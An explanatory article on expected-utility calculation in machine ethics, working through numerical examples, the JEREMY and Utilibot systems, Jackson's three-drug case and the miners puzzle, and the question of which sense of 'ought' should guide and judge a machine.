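# Expected-utility calculation in machine moral choice: weighing probable and improbable outcomes for several people

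## How the calculation works

Expected-utility calculation is a method for choosing among actions whose results are uncertain. A person or machine lists the possible outcomes of each action and gives each outcome a probability and a number for how good or bad it would be. The chooser multiplies the two for each outcome, adds up the products for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. Expectation values go back to the seventeenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk. Maximising expected utility later became the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, and some builders of machines that make moral choices adopted it. Their field, machine ethics, combines computer science with moral philosophy. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) describes the field's emphasis as designing machines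 that could act ethically on their own. A moral choice usually affects several people, so a machine using this method has to add over people as well as outcomes.

An action is anything the machine could do, including nothing. An outcome is one complete way things could turn out after an action, for everyone affected. If the choice affects only Ann and Ben, "Ann recovers" is not yet an outcome, because it leaves Ben's fate open; "Ann recovers and Ben loses his sight" is one. The outcomes of an action exclude one another, and their probabilities, each taken on the supposition that the machine performs that action, add up to 1. Utility is the number that says how good or bad an outcome is, for one person or in total. The expected utility of an action is then the sum, over all its possible outcomes, of probability times utility:

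$$EU(a)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid a)\sum_{i}u_i(o)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $o$ runs over its possible outcomes, $i$ runs over the people affected, and $u_i(o)$ is the utility of outcome $o$ for person $i$. The outer sum is ordinary decision theory, but the inner sum rests on a moral assumption that probability theory does not require, namely that the total utility of an outcome is the sum of its utilities for each person.

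Because the formula contains only products and sums, the order of adding makes no difference. The machine can add up everyone's utility for each outcome, then weight the totals by probability and sum them, or it can work out each person's expected utility, then add those together. When only lives count, the same sum gives expected deaths. Many risk analysts call that number "the risk" of an accident, a usage that the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 introduced to their field.

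### Ann and Ben

Suppose a machine must choose between two actions that affect Ann and Ben. Action Y gives each of them +1 for certain. Action X has three possible outcomes.

| Outcome of X | Probability | Ann | Ben | Total | Probability × total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 70% | +10 | −2 | +8 | +5.6 |
| Middle | 25% | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst | 5% | 0 | −60 | −60 | −3.0 |

Adding by outcome gives action X an expected utility of 5.6 + 0 − 3 = 2.6. Adding by person, we get 0.7 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.5 for Ann and −(0.7 × 2) − (0.25 × 2) − (0.05 × 60) = −4.9 for Ben, which also sum to 2.6. Action Y has an expected utility of 2, so the machine chooses X, although Ben loses something in every outcome of X.

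If the best outcome stays at 70% and probability shifts from the middle outcome to the worst one, the expected utility of X is 5.6 − 60$p$, where $p$ is the probability of the worst outcome. It is 2.6 when $p$ is 5%, 2 when $p$ is 6%, and 1.4 when $p$ is 7%. The break-even probability is 6%, where the two actions have equal expected utility. Above it, the calculation favors the other action. Raising the probability of the least likely outcome from 5% to 6% is therefore enough to eliminate X's advantage.

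Changing the probability of the best outcome affects X much less. To lower X to 2 by moving probability from the best outcome to the middle one, the best outcome's chance would have to fall from 70% to 62.5%. Each percentage point moved this way lowers X by only 0.08, while each point moved from the middle outcome to the worst lowers it by 0.6, because the totals for the middle and worst outcomes are much further apart.

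This is awkward in practice because rare outcomes are also the ones with the least data. In a record of a hundred past cases, the difference between 5% and 6% is one case. The standard error of a 5% estimate (its typical error from chance alone) shrinks to one percentage point, the whole margin here, only after about 475 cases. A designer who never thought of the worst outcome, and added its 5% to the middle one's probability, would compute 5.6 for X and see no difficulty.

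### Where the numbers come from

The probability in the formula may be a degree of belief, an objective chance, or the degree of belief that the evidence warrants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that the formalism works with any of them. For a machine, the source of the figure matters more. It may be a statistic, such as the share of past patients who reacted badly to a drug, or an estimate that a model trained on past cases makes from the features of the new one. The user may also type it in, as with JEREMY, an early program that adds up pleasure. The Utilibot, a household robot that Christopher Cloos proposed in 2005, would use Bayesian networks, which record how likely one event is given others, and then take the action with the highest expected utility. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe it as a realistic thought experiment, so it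 can show how a designer would assemble the parts but not how well they work.

Utilities come from an objective function, a rule by which the designer assigns a number to each outcome in advance. Philosophers differ on what this number measures. The classical utilitarians (Bentham, Mill, Sidgwick) took it to measure pleasure or happiness, most decision theorists today take it to measure preference, and the philosopher John Broome takes it to measure how good things objectively are. None of these accounts provides a way to measure utility, so someone has to choose the numbers. In the simplest dilemmas, designers count survivors. For more complex ones, they can use measures such as the quality-adjusted life year, which counts a year in poor health as less than a full one, but Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that a different measure can give a different result. Another household robot in their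 survey, by Van Dang and colleagues (2017), scores each possible response to a family member's request against each of Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and carries out the response with the highest total, which may be a refusal.

The designer has to assign the outcomes the right values, as well as rank them correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If staying dry with the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry without the umbrella 10, then taking it has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4. If the values are instead 4, 2 and 8, taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice even though the ranking of the outcomes hasn't changed.

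Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every outcome, never changes which action has the highest expected utility, so only the relative distances between utilities matter. With several people, the designer may also shift one person's zero point, but must not stretch only one person's scale, because that can change the choice.

### Known and unknown probabilities

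The 5% in the example looked like a known probability. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) proposed reserving "risk" for measurable uncertainty and "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. Decision theorists similarly distinguish decisions under risk, where the probabilities are known, from decisions under uncertainty, where they are unknown or only partly known.

Very few real decisions are decisions under risk, where the probabilities are known. Hansson (2004) argued in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that the only clear cases are textbook ones, with dice or coins that everyone takes to be fair. He held that when people treat an ordinary decision as one under risk, they have chosen to simplify its description. A machine that runs the formula has that simplification built in, because the formula needs a single probability for each outcome, whether measured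 or guessed.

A machine might represent its uncertainty more accurately with a range of probabilities than with a single number. Suppose the worst outcome of X has a probability somewhere between 2% and 10%, with any increase again taken from the probability of the middle outcome. The expected utility of X then ranges from 4.4 down to −0.4, which includes Y's expected utility of 2. Philosophers disagree about how to choose in such cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* sets out the main positions. One is that it is indeterminate what the chooser ought to do. A more permissive view allows an action if it has the highest expected utility on at least one probability in the range, which here allows both X and Y. Critics object that this view would allow nearly everything when ranges are wide. Other theories include an aversion to unknown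 probabilities and do give a definite answer. For instance, a rule that ranks actions by the lowest expected utility in their range picks Y.

That last rule is usable, but its result depends on the pessimistic end of the range, which someone has to choose. If the machine had set the upper limit at 5% instead of 10%, it would have chosen X under the same rule.

### What the sum takes for granted

Suppose the probabilities are beyond dispute. The total still depends on some moral commitments that are easy to miss in the arithmetic.

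Expected-utility calculation assumes that every good and every harm fits on one scale. Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, object that there is no clear or agreed method for putting a single number on every outcome. In their example, an objective function counts an injury as −10 and a death as −100. Ten injuries then equal one death, which they say does not match intuition. Setting death at −10,000 only raises the rate to a thousand injuries per death. Removing the rate altogether requires a lexical priority, a ranking in which any amount of one consideration outweighs every amount of a lower one. But under that ranking the slightest extra chance of a death outweighs any number of certain injuries, and a machine that followed it could hardly drive a car. A defender of the single scale can add that anyone who chooses between a risk of injury and a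 risk of death has already accepted some rate, even if they never stated it. This seems right, but it shows only that some trade-off is unavoidable and leaves open whether one fixed rate fits every case.

Comparing utilities between people is harder to defend on some interpretations of utility than on others. If Ann's utilities record only her preferences and Ben's record only his, no set of preferences covers both people, and there is no reason to think that her 10 equals his 10. In the example, if each unit of Ben's utility counts as $k$ units of Ann's, X is worth 7.5 − 4.9$k$ and Y is worth 1 + $k$. The two are equal when $k$ is about 1.10, so an error of about ten percent in $k$ can reverse the choice. The difficulty shrinks if the numbers measure something people have in common, such as years of healthy life, though the designer must then defend the claim that a year is worth the same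 to everyone.

The sum also does not depend on who bears the risk. Under X, Ann expects to gain 7.5 and Ben expects to lose 4.9. An action from which each expected to gain 1.3 would score the same 2.6, so the machine would not prefer it. Some accept this on principle, and a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi derives a form of utilitarianism from expected utility theory, impartiality and little else. Expected utility theory alone does not require it, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the utility of an outcome need only express how much reason there is to choose it. A designer could therefore lower an outcome's utility because of who caused a harm, or replace the plain total with some other increasing function of it. The plain double sum is risk-neutral, but a function that rises ever more slowly as the total grows makes the machine risk-averse, meaning that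 it will give up some expected utility, as the plain sum counts it, for a narrower spread of outcomes. A function that rises ever faster makes the machine risk-seeking.

If each of ten people can end up in any of three conditions, there are 59,049 possible outcomes. The machine can avoid weighing every one by calculating each person's expected utility separately and adding the results, which takes thirty products and requires only each person's own chances. Estimating those chances can still take a lot of work, and Tolmeijer and colleagues list the amount of computation required among the main obstacles to machines that maximise utility. Philosophers therefore distinguish a criterion of right, which says what makes an action correct, from a decision procedure, which a chooser carries out. Expected utility can serve as a criterion of right even where nobody could use it as a decision procedure.

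### How common the method is

Kolker and colleagues write that most existing approaches in machine ethics either assume that the results of actions are certain or maximise expected utility, citing a survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues of 49 papers describing 48 machines. The survey sorts systems by ethical theory and technique, not by how they treat uncertainty, but its figures suggest that assuming certainty is more common. In fifteen of the papers the machine follows rules or duties (deontology), and in nine it judges actions by their results (consequentialism). Most of the rest mix theories, leave the choice of theory open or are hard to classify. Logical reasoning is the most common technique, and only five papers appear under probabilistic reasoning, alone or combined with another technique.

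So expected utility is common mainly among machines that handle uncertainty. Kolker and colleagues give later examples, including a system by Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman (2021) that chooses actions by a vote among several moral theories but still handles uncertain outcomes by taking expectations. It is hard to say how far this pattern holds across the field. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a review of machines that learn from rewards, describes the 2020 survey as the only systematic review of machine ethics and cautions that no such review is likely to be exhaustive.

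## JEREMY, a program that adds up pleasure

JEREMY is about the simplest program that could calculate expected utility. The computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built it at the start of a project on whether a machine can compute what is right. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) explain in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* that they began with hedonistic act utilitarianism because it is the one theory that clearly tries to make ethics computable. The theory holds that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure (pleasure minus displeasure), counting everyone's pleasure equally. The program shares its name with Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who helped create the theory and called its procedure "moral arithmetic".

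The user types in an action and the name of a person it affects, then chooses an amount of pleasure or displeasure and its likelihood. The amount can be very pleasurable (scored as 2), somewhat pleasurable (1), neither (0), somewhat displeasurable (−1) or very displeasurable (−2). The likelihood can be very likely (0.8), somewhat likely (0.5) or not very likely (0.2). The user repeats this for every person and every action. JEREMY multiplies each amount by its likelihood, adds the products for each action, and shows the action with the highest total. If several actions tie for the highest total, it shows them all, because the theory treats them as equally right.

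The program has to be more definite than the theory, because "likely to produce the greatest net pleasure" could mean either "most likely to turn out best" or "greatest in expected utility". Suppose an action has a 60% chance of +1 and a 40% chance of −10, while doing nothing gives 0. The action will probably turn out better than doing nothing, but its expected utility is −3.4. JEREMY multiplies amounts by likelihoods, so it uses the second reading.

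Bentham asked for more information than JEREMY does. Lander University's *The Hedonistic Calculus*, a teaching page, lists his seven dimensions of a pleasure or pain: intensity, duration, certainty, propinquity (how soon it comes), fecundity (its chance of leading to more of the same kind), purity (its chance of not leading to the opposite kind) and extent (how many people it affects). JEREMY keeps certainty as the likelihood and extent as the list of names. Intensity goes into the amount, and so must duration if the user thinks of it. The Andersons later wrote out a version in which duration is a separate factor:

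$$\text{total net pleasure}=\sum_{\text{people}}\text{intensity}\times\text{duration}\times\text{probability}$$

If duration is measured in days, a mild headache that lasts a month scores −30 and a day of severe pain scores −2. On JEREMY's screen, the headache would probably score −1 and could not score below −2.

Leaving out propinquity may not matter much. Lander University suggests measuring it by asking people how much money they would accept for waiting, and gives the example of a student who was indifferent between $1 in a week and $110 in a year. A machine that discounted pain at that rate would count a harm next year at less than a hundredth of the same harm next week. Leaving out fecundity and purity matters more. A sleeping pill may give one good night and then months of dependence, so JEREMY's user has to work out the net effect before choosing an amount.

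### A birthday party

Suppose Ann is deciding how to spend her birthday. Action A is a party at home. Ann would love it, her neighbor Ben might mind the noise, and Cal, a guest with a nut allergy, might have a bad reaction to the food. Action B is a quiet dinner out, which affects only Ann.

| Person | A: party | Score | B: dinner | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Very pleasurable, very likely | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | Somewhat pleasurable, very likely | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |
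| Ben | Somewhat displeasurable, somewhat likely | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | No effect | 0 |
| Cal | Very displeasurable, not very likely | −2 × 0.2 = −0.4 | No effect | 0 |
| Total | | 0.7 | | 0.8 |

JEREMY recommends the dinner. But if the user meant a 7% chance by "not very likely", Cal's entry should be −0.14, which gives the party a total of 0.96 and makes it the better choice. In general, the party is worth 1.1 − 2$p$, where $p$ is the probability of Cal's reaction, so it is better than the dinner only if $p$ is below 15%.

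### How likely is "not very likely"?

Intelligence analysts had run into this problem half a century earlier. In March 1951 the CIA's estimators called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds they had meant. Kent had meant about 65%, and the official had understood something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

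He and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a scale to prevent such misunderstandings. Their first attempt had eleven grades. They gave it up because intelligence data could not support such fine distinctions, and because readers would miss them anyway. The second had five:

| Phrase | Probability | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6% |
| Probable | 75% | 12% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10% |
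| Probably not | 30% | 10% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5% |

Kent's reasons for dropping the longer scale are also a fair defense of JEREMY's short menu. But JEREMY's three likelihoods fall within Kent's three middle grades, so the menu has no option for either end of his scale. The 7% in the party example is Kent's figure for "almost certainly not". He told readers to take "unlikely" to mean about one chance in four, and at that probability the party scores only 0.6.

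JEREMY's numbers are close to published averages. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, pooled human ratings of 115 expressions from earlier psychological research and got 85% for "very likely", 59% for "somewhat likely" and 21% for "not likely". A 2021 review of medical studies, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, puts "very likely" at 84%. With Duan and colleagues' figures, the party scores 0.69 and the dinner 0.85, so the dinner still wins. If the user had meant "very unlikely", which averages 12%, the party would narrowly win.

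Individual answers vary around the averages, and this can change JEREMY's advice. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's survey from Kent's time, collected answers from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. Wark counted a phrase as agreed if at least 70% of answers came within ten percentage points of the most common one. "Probably" and "unlikely" met this standard, but "possibly" and "serious possibility" did not. For "unlikely" the most common answer was 20%, the same as JEREMY's lowest likelihood, and the agreed range ran from 10% to 30%. At 10% the party scores 0.9 and at 30% it scores 0.5, so two people who agree by Wark's standard should get opposite advice about Ann's birthday. In the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*, a 2019 internet survey mostly of undergraduates, the middle half of the answers for "unlikely" still lay between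 10% and 30%.

One easy remedy is to print the numbers next to the words. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. People's ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32% on average without any guide, and by 66% when the official range appeared in brackets after the phrase. Putting the same numbers behind a link, or in a box that appeared under the mouse pointer, helped much less. JEREMY's users choose words instead of reading them, but a menu with numbers, such as "not very likely (20%)", would probably help them too.

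Another remedy is to ask each user once what the words mean to them. Several reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* suggest that each person uses such words fairly consistently, even though people differ widely from one another. But other studies find that the meaning shifts with context. Wintle and colleagues mention severity as one influence, which is a problem for expected-utility calculation because the utility already includes severity. If the user moves Cal's reaction up to "somewhat likely" because it would be so terrible, the entry goes from −0.4 to −1, and the calculation counts severity twice.

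### Errors that pull in opposite directions

JEREMY's menu doesn't let even a user who understands the words perfectly enter a remote danger or a very great one. The lowest likelihood is 0.2, so the program gives a one-in-a-million harm 200,000 times its proper weight. It counts a certain result at only 0.8. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that people similarly tend to overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones when they are expressed in words.

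JEREMY's amounts are wrong in the opposite direction, because death can score no worse than −2, which is twice a mild displeasure. Suppose death is really 10,000 times as bad as a mild displeasure. A one-in-a-million chance of death should then score −0.01, but JEREMY scores it −0.4, which is forty times too much. A one-in-five chance should score −2,000, but JEREMY again gives −0.4, which is 5,000 times too little and less than the 0.5 it deducts for Ben's even chance of a noisy evening. The errors cancel out only by luck, and the program generally gives far too much weight to remote dangers and far too little to serious ones.

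Hedonism makes death even harder to enter, because a sudden, painless death involves no displeasure and a literal-minded user could score it 0. The victim does lose later pleasure, which the formula with duration can represent. If Cal would otherwise have forty years of mildly pleasant life, or 14,600 days, then a one-in-five chance of death counts as a loss of 2,920 on that formula, compared with at most 0.5 for Ben's evening. A designer could also add smaller likelihoods to the menu, although very small probabilities cause their own problems when the amounts can be very large.

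### One entry for each person

Cal would probably enjoy the party if nothing went wrong. But JEREMY accepts only one amount and one likelihood for each person under each action, so the user has to enter either the enjoyment or the allergic reaction. If the user enters the reaction, the party scores 0.7, which is less than the dinner. If the user enters a very likely mild pleasure, Cal contributes +0.8 and the party scores 1.9. Adding both outcomes gives Cal 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and the party 1.5, well above the dinner. The program's advice therefore depends on which of Cal's possible outcomes the user thinks of first.

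The user could try to get around this by entering Cal twice, once for each outcome. This works here because the two likelihoods add up to 1. If Cal's reaction were "somewhat likely", the total would be 1.3, which is impossible for outcomes that exclude each other. A program that took all of a person's possible outcomes together could check the total, but JEREMY handles each entry separately.

### What the machine does better

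Anderson and colleagues argue that a machine could follow hedonistic act utilitarianism at least as well as a person, and perhaps better, given the same data. An ideal version of JEREMY would avoid three human faults. People tend to estimate where the theory calls for exact arithmetic, they favor themselves and their friends, and they overlook some of the actions open to them.

The condition "given the same data" matters most, however. Anyone could have done the sums for Ann's birthday on paper, and the verdict depended on the entries. The program treats all names alike, but a user who is fond of Ann can give her a 2 where a stranger would get a 1, or leave Ben off the list. JEREMY also compares only the actions its user enters. A third plan, a party without nuts, would score 1.1 and beat the other two. The Andersons imagined an adviser that would prompt its user to think of further actions,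 which would have helped more here than the arithmetic did.

### The rights objection

The authors gave up the theory for a different reason. They judged a theory of right action by four standards: it should be consistent, cover every dilemma, be practical to follow and agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They thought hedonistic act utilitarianism could meet all but the last. They wrote that most ethicists believe it can permit violating one person's rights if that makes the total greater, for example by killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

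JEREMY scores the killing above doing nothing. Relative to doing nothing, the victim's very likely death counts −1.6 and each of the five very likely rescues counts +1.6, for a total of 6.4. Even if each of the five is "not very likely" to survive, the total is still positive, at 5 × 0.4 − 1.6 = 0.4. With exact probabilities, the victim's certain death would count −2 and the five rescues +2 in total, so the two options would tie. The killing scores higher in this case only because the program's highest likelihood is 0.8.

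Some of the trouble comes from the scale. On JEREMY's numbers, three very likely mild pleasures outweigh one very likely death, and hardly any utilitarian would defend that. A finer scale would remove this example but not the one about five lives. John Stuart Mill, Bentham's successor, tried to answer that kind of case in *Utilitarianism* by arguing that justice is a matter of utility, since rights protect the security that everyone needs. Anderson and colleagues call the attempt heroic but side with his critics.

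*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, a reply to the Andersons, defends a utilitarian machine in another way. The essay uses the philosopher R. M. Hare's distinction between two levels of moral thinking. A chooser should calculate when it has full information and enough time, and otherwise follow ordinary moral rules, including respect for rights, because those rules have developed to guide people toward good results. The essay's example is HedonMed, an imagined medical agent that follows such rules whenever it lacks the time or information to finish its calculation.

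The argument has some force under uncertainty. Suppose a machine calculates that killing one person will save five, but such conclusions are right only one time in ten, and otherwise the victim dies for nothing. The expected number of lives saved is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, while one person is killed. The break-even probability is 20%, and a machine whose estimated reliability is lower than that should keep to the rule.

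On this account, though, rights protect people only while the machine is badly informed. The essay accepts that HedonMed would override a patient's autonomy on rare occasions, and questions whether intuition should outrank a careful calculation. Anyone who thinks the victim has a claim not to be killed, however reliable the estimate, will find the objection unanswered. The essay's account of which actions are good enough also has problems. It calls an action adequate if it makes some people happier without making anyone unhappy. That would rule out killing one person to save five, but it would also rule out Ann's party, because Ben minds the noise. Yet the essay says a doctor should leave Paul in mild pain so that Peter can have the drug he needs to survive.

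Anderson and colleagues turned instead to W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who held that we have several duties, any of which a stronger one can override. They made the duty not to harm stronger than the duty to do good, to account for the intuition that it is wrong to kill one person to save five. But they did not make it absolute, and in *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a published interview, Susan Anderson still held that no duty should be. Their next program, MedEthEx, advises health workers on whether to challenge a patient who refuses treatment. It keeps the scale from −2 to 2 but uses it to rate how far an action satisfies or violates each duty, with no separate entry for likelihood. A score of −2 for harm means that the action "will likely cause severe harm". A 60% chance and a 95% chance of severe harm would presumably both get −2, so MedEthEx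 handles uncertainty worse than JEREMY, although it handles conflicts between duties better.

### Utilibot

JEREMY's probabilities might improve if the machine calculated them itself, as the Utilibot would. In *The Utilibot Project*, Cloos (2005) wanted the Utilibot to mop floors, make tea and watch over its owner's health. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2005) published his proposal in the same symposium volume as a paper by the Andersons and Armen on implementing ethical theories.

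Two Bayesian networks would replace the user's input. One models the owner, starting with a medical questionnaire and statistics, then updating its probabilities as a wearable monitor measures heart rhythm, blood pressure and other signs. The other models the house, including the probability of a fall if the floor is wet. A decision network connects both to the robot's possible actions and the utilities of their results. A Markov decision process, which can plan over several steps, then finds the action with the highest expected utility in each state the robot might encounter.

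If there is a 30% chance that the owner will walk through the kitchen while the floor is drying, and a 2% chance of falling on a wet floor, the chance of a fall is 0.6%. Cloos suggests that the robot could ask whether the owner will be in the kitchen within the next twenty minutes. If the owner says no, and this lowers the chance of walking through to 1%, the chance of a fall drops to 0.02%. JEREMY would count the chance of a fall as 20% in both cases.

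Better probabilities don't make up for poorly chosen utilities, however. Cloos gives death a utility of −1,000 and optimal vital signs +1,000, and suggests −800 for a fever of 104°F (40°C). With these numbers, the robot should choose a gamble between death and perfect health over the certainty of that fever whenever the chance of death is below 90%. The planner might partly correct this, since it also takes later states into account and people recover from fevers. Cloos argues that his scale isn't arbitrary because the normal values of vital signs are fixed for our species. Those values are fixed, but they don't determine how much worse it is to die than to have a fever.

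The first Utilibot would also look after only one person, because it needs a separate profile for everyone it tracks. Cloos would add a second person in version 3.0, for which he suggests game theory, the study of choices that depend on what others choose. Game theory might help the robot predict how two people will react to each other, but it would not determine how much risk to one person's health is acceptable for the sake of the other's. JEREMY uses crude numbers, but it does have a rule for such trade-offs, which is to give everyone the same weight.

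## Three drugs: choosing when the best action is unknown

JEREMY's user can enter only one outcome for each person, so the program can't represent a drug that will either cure a patient or kill him. The philosopher Frank Jackson described a well-known case involving two such drugs in 1991, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. Of drugs B and C, one will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which.

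Suppose a complete cure is worth 100, a partial cure 80 and death 0. Suppose also that A is certain to produce a partial cure, and that B and C are equally likely to be the complete cure.

| Drug | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Jill should prescribe A, although she is certain it isn't the best drug for John. One of the other two would be better, but she doesn't know which, and she would risk his life by guessing.

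A value of 80 for the partial cure is too low for a skin complaint, because it implies that Jill should accept a risk of death of almost one in five to turn a partial cure into a complete one. The encyclopedia uses 100, 90 and −100, which puts the partial cure at 95 on a scale from 0 to 100 and makes the highest acceptable risk 5%. Most doctors would probably put it above 99.99. A higher value strengthens the case for A, so 80 is good enough for the arithmetic.

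A similar case about trapped miners avoids this problem because its outcomes differ only in the number of lives saved. Derek Parfit (1988) describes miners trapped by rising floodwater in *What We Together Do*. He credited the idea to a footnote in Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), so the case often carries Regan's name. In the version that Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010) made standard in *Ifs and Oughts*, ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, and blocking the wrong one drowns them all. If the rescuers block neither, only the lowest miner drowns. At even odds, blocking a shaft saves five miners on average, while blocking neither saves nine for certain. Kolodny and MacFarlane think the rescuers should block neither shaft according to most reasonable moral theories,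 not only utilitarian ones.

### What Jill ought to do

"What ought Jill to do?" can mean several things. In the objective (or fact-relative) sense, she ought to prescribe whichever drug will in fact cure John. In the belief-relative sense, she ought to do what is best given the probabilities she actually holds. In the evidence-relative sense, she ought to do what is best given the probabilities her evidence supports. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who defends the evidence-relative sense, has a variant of the case in which the three senses give different answers. According to the review of *Living with Uncertainty* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one drug in this variant would in fact be best for John, Jill believes that another would be, and her evidence supports the third.

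The same can happen in a machine. Suppose trial results support a 90% chance that B is the cure, but a prescribing program misreads them and stores 50%, and the cure is actually C. Then the program ought to prescribe A on its beliefs (80 against 50), B on its evidence (90 against 80) and C on the facts.

Philosophers disagree about which of these three senses settles what someone really ought to do, or whether all three are legitimate. G. E. Moore held that we ought to do what will actually turn out best. An obvious objection is that Jill can't follow this advice. Moore replied that we may be justified in saying that we ought to do something if it will probably turn out best. Kolodny and MacFarlane point out that this doesn't help the rescuers, who know that blocking neither shaft isn't the best action. Fred Feldman doubts that utilitarians can escape the objection by turning to expected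 utility, and for most real choices he has a point, because a real doctor would have to find the probabilities and utilities that Jackson's case supplies.

Zimmerman argues against Moore's view by appealing to what a conscientious person would do, and his argument needs Jackson's safe third option. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* explains why. If Jill could only give or withhold one risky drug, she could withhold it without doing anything she believed to be wrong, because she wouldn't know what she ought to do. In Jackson's case, she knows that prescribing drug A is wrong by Moore's standard, yet it is plainly the conscientious choice. A defender of the objective view can reply that a conscientious person will knowingly do a small wrong to avoid risking a terrible one. *A consequentialist distinction between what we ought to do and ought to try*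 (2008) proposes a compromise in which we ought to do what maximises actual value but ought to *try* to do what maximises expected value. Everyone in this debate ends up recommending drug A, so someone building a machine doesn't need to know who is right.

The belief-relative sense has trouble with advice. Suppose the rescuer says "I ought to block neither shaft" and an adviser who knows where the miners are replies "No, you ought to block shaft A". The adviser seems to be right and to be disagreeing with the rescuer. But if "ought" refers to the rescuer's own beliefs, the rescuer's statement was true and the adviser's is false. Kolodny and MacFarlane argue that giving each speaker a separate sense of "ought" doesn't help, because the two then wouldn't be disagreeing. They add that one sense for the full facts and another for the rescuer's evidence wouldn't cover the advice of a second adviser,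 who doesn't know where the miners are but knows how the water will flow, and can see that blocking shaft A is now the way to save nine for certain.

For a machine, it makes sense to use different standards for guiding it and for judging it. It can only calculate with the probabilities it holds, so the belief-relative sense has to guide it. An instruction to use the probabilities that the evidence supports adds nothing at the moment of choice, although it gives the designer a reason to make the program check its file first. The evidence-relative sense is better for judging the program afterwards. The program that misread its file did the sum correctly and still needs repair. By the objective standard, every prescription of A would be a mistake, and a program that prescribed B at even odds and happened to cure John would have done well. Parfit keeps that standard but separates it from blame.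 On his view it may have been objectively wrong for Hitler's parents to have a child, and they were not to blame because they could not have known. (Sven Ove Hansson's proposal to judge a choice in retrospect from each of its possible outcomes is a different test from judging it by the one that occurred.)

We can judge the program's probabilities better from the outcomes of many patients than from the outcome of one. Jonathan Baron (2017), in *Uncertainty and Probability within Utilitarian Theory*, describes two checks. Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and they discriminate well if events that happen get higher probabilities than events that don't. The Brier score combines the two by adding up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. A forecast of 70% rain, 10% snow and 20% clear sky, followed by rain, scores 0.3² +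 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.14, where 0 is perfect. Baron recommends the score for cases where the forecaster doesn't know what decisions will depend on the forecast. But we know Jill's decision. If the correct probability is 75%, an estimate of 55% does no harm because she prescribes A either way, while an estimate of 85% could kill John by leading her to prescribe a different drug.

### Acting on the most probable outcome

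Parfit rejects the shortcut of acting as if the most probable state of affairs were certain. In these cases, the shortcut means choosing the action most likely to turn out best, which is the reading of utilitarianism that JEREMY doesn't follow.

If new evidence raises the chance that B is the cure to 60%, a machine following the shortcut prescribes B. But B's expected utility is then 60, against 80 for A, and B only matches A when its chance of being the cure reaches 80%. If the machine gave B to a thousand patients in this position, each with an independent 60% chance, it would cure about 600 completely and kill about 400, whereas A would partly cure all of them. In the miners case the shortcut fails over a wider range, because the rescuers should not block a shaft until they are at least 90% sure that the miners are in it.

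The shortcut can also make a machine too passive. Baron's example is a medical rule that calls for a biopsy when the chance of cancer is above 30%, and for another screening test in six months when it is between 10% and 30%. At 40% the patient probably doesn't have cancer, so a machine that acted on the most probable outcome would order neither the biopsy nor the test.

As with the umbrella, ranking the outcomes isn't enough to settle the choice. Kolodny and MacFarlane give the example of a driver at a blind intersection on a country road, who should slow down although very probably no car is coming. If the hazard were a mud puddle, speeding through might be fine at the same odds. In Jill's case, the shortcut would be safe only if a partial cure were worth 50 or less, because then the more likely of B and C would always do at least as well as A.

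Machines that reason by logic alone, which are common in machine ethics, can reach an even worse conclusion. If the miners are in shaft A, the rescuers ought to block A, and if they are in shaft B, the rescuers ought to block B. The miners are in one or the other, so it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts. Each step looks valid, but the conclusion is disastrous. Kolodny and MacFarlane reject the general rule that "if P, then Q" and "P" together imply "Q". Logicians are still proposing other solutions, including one in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2025).

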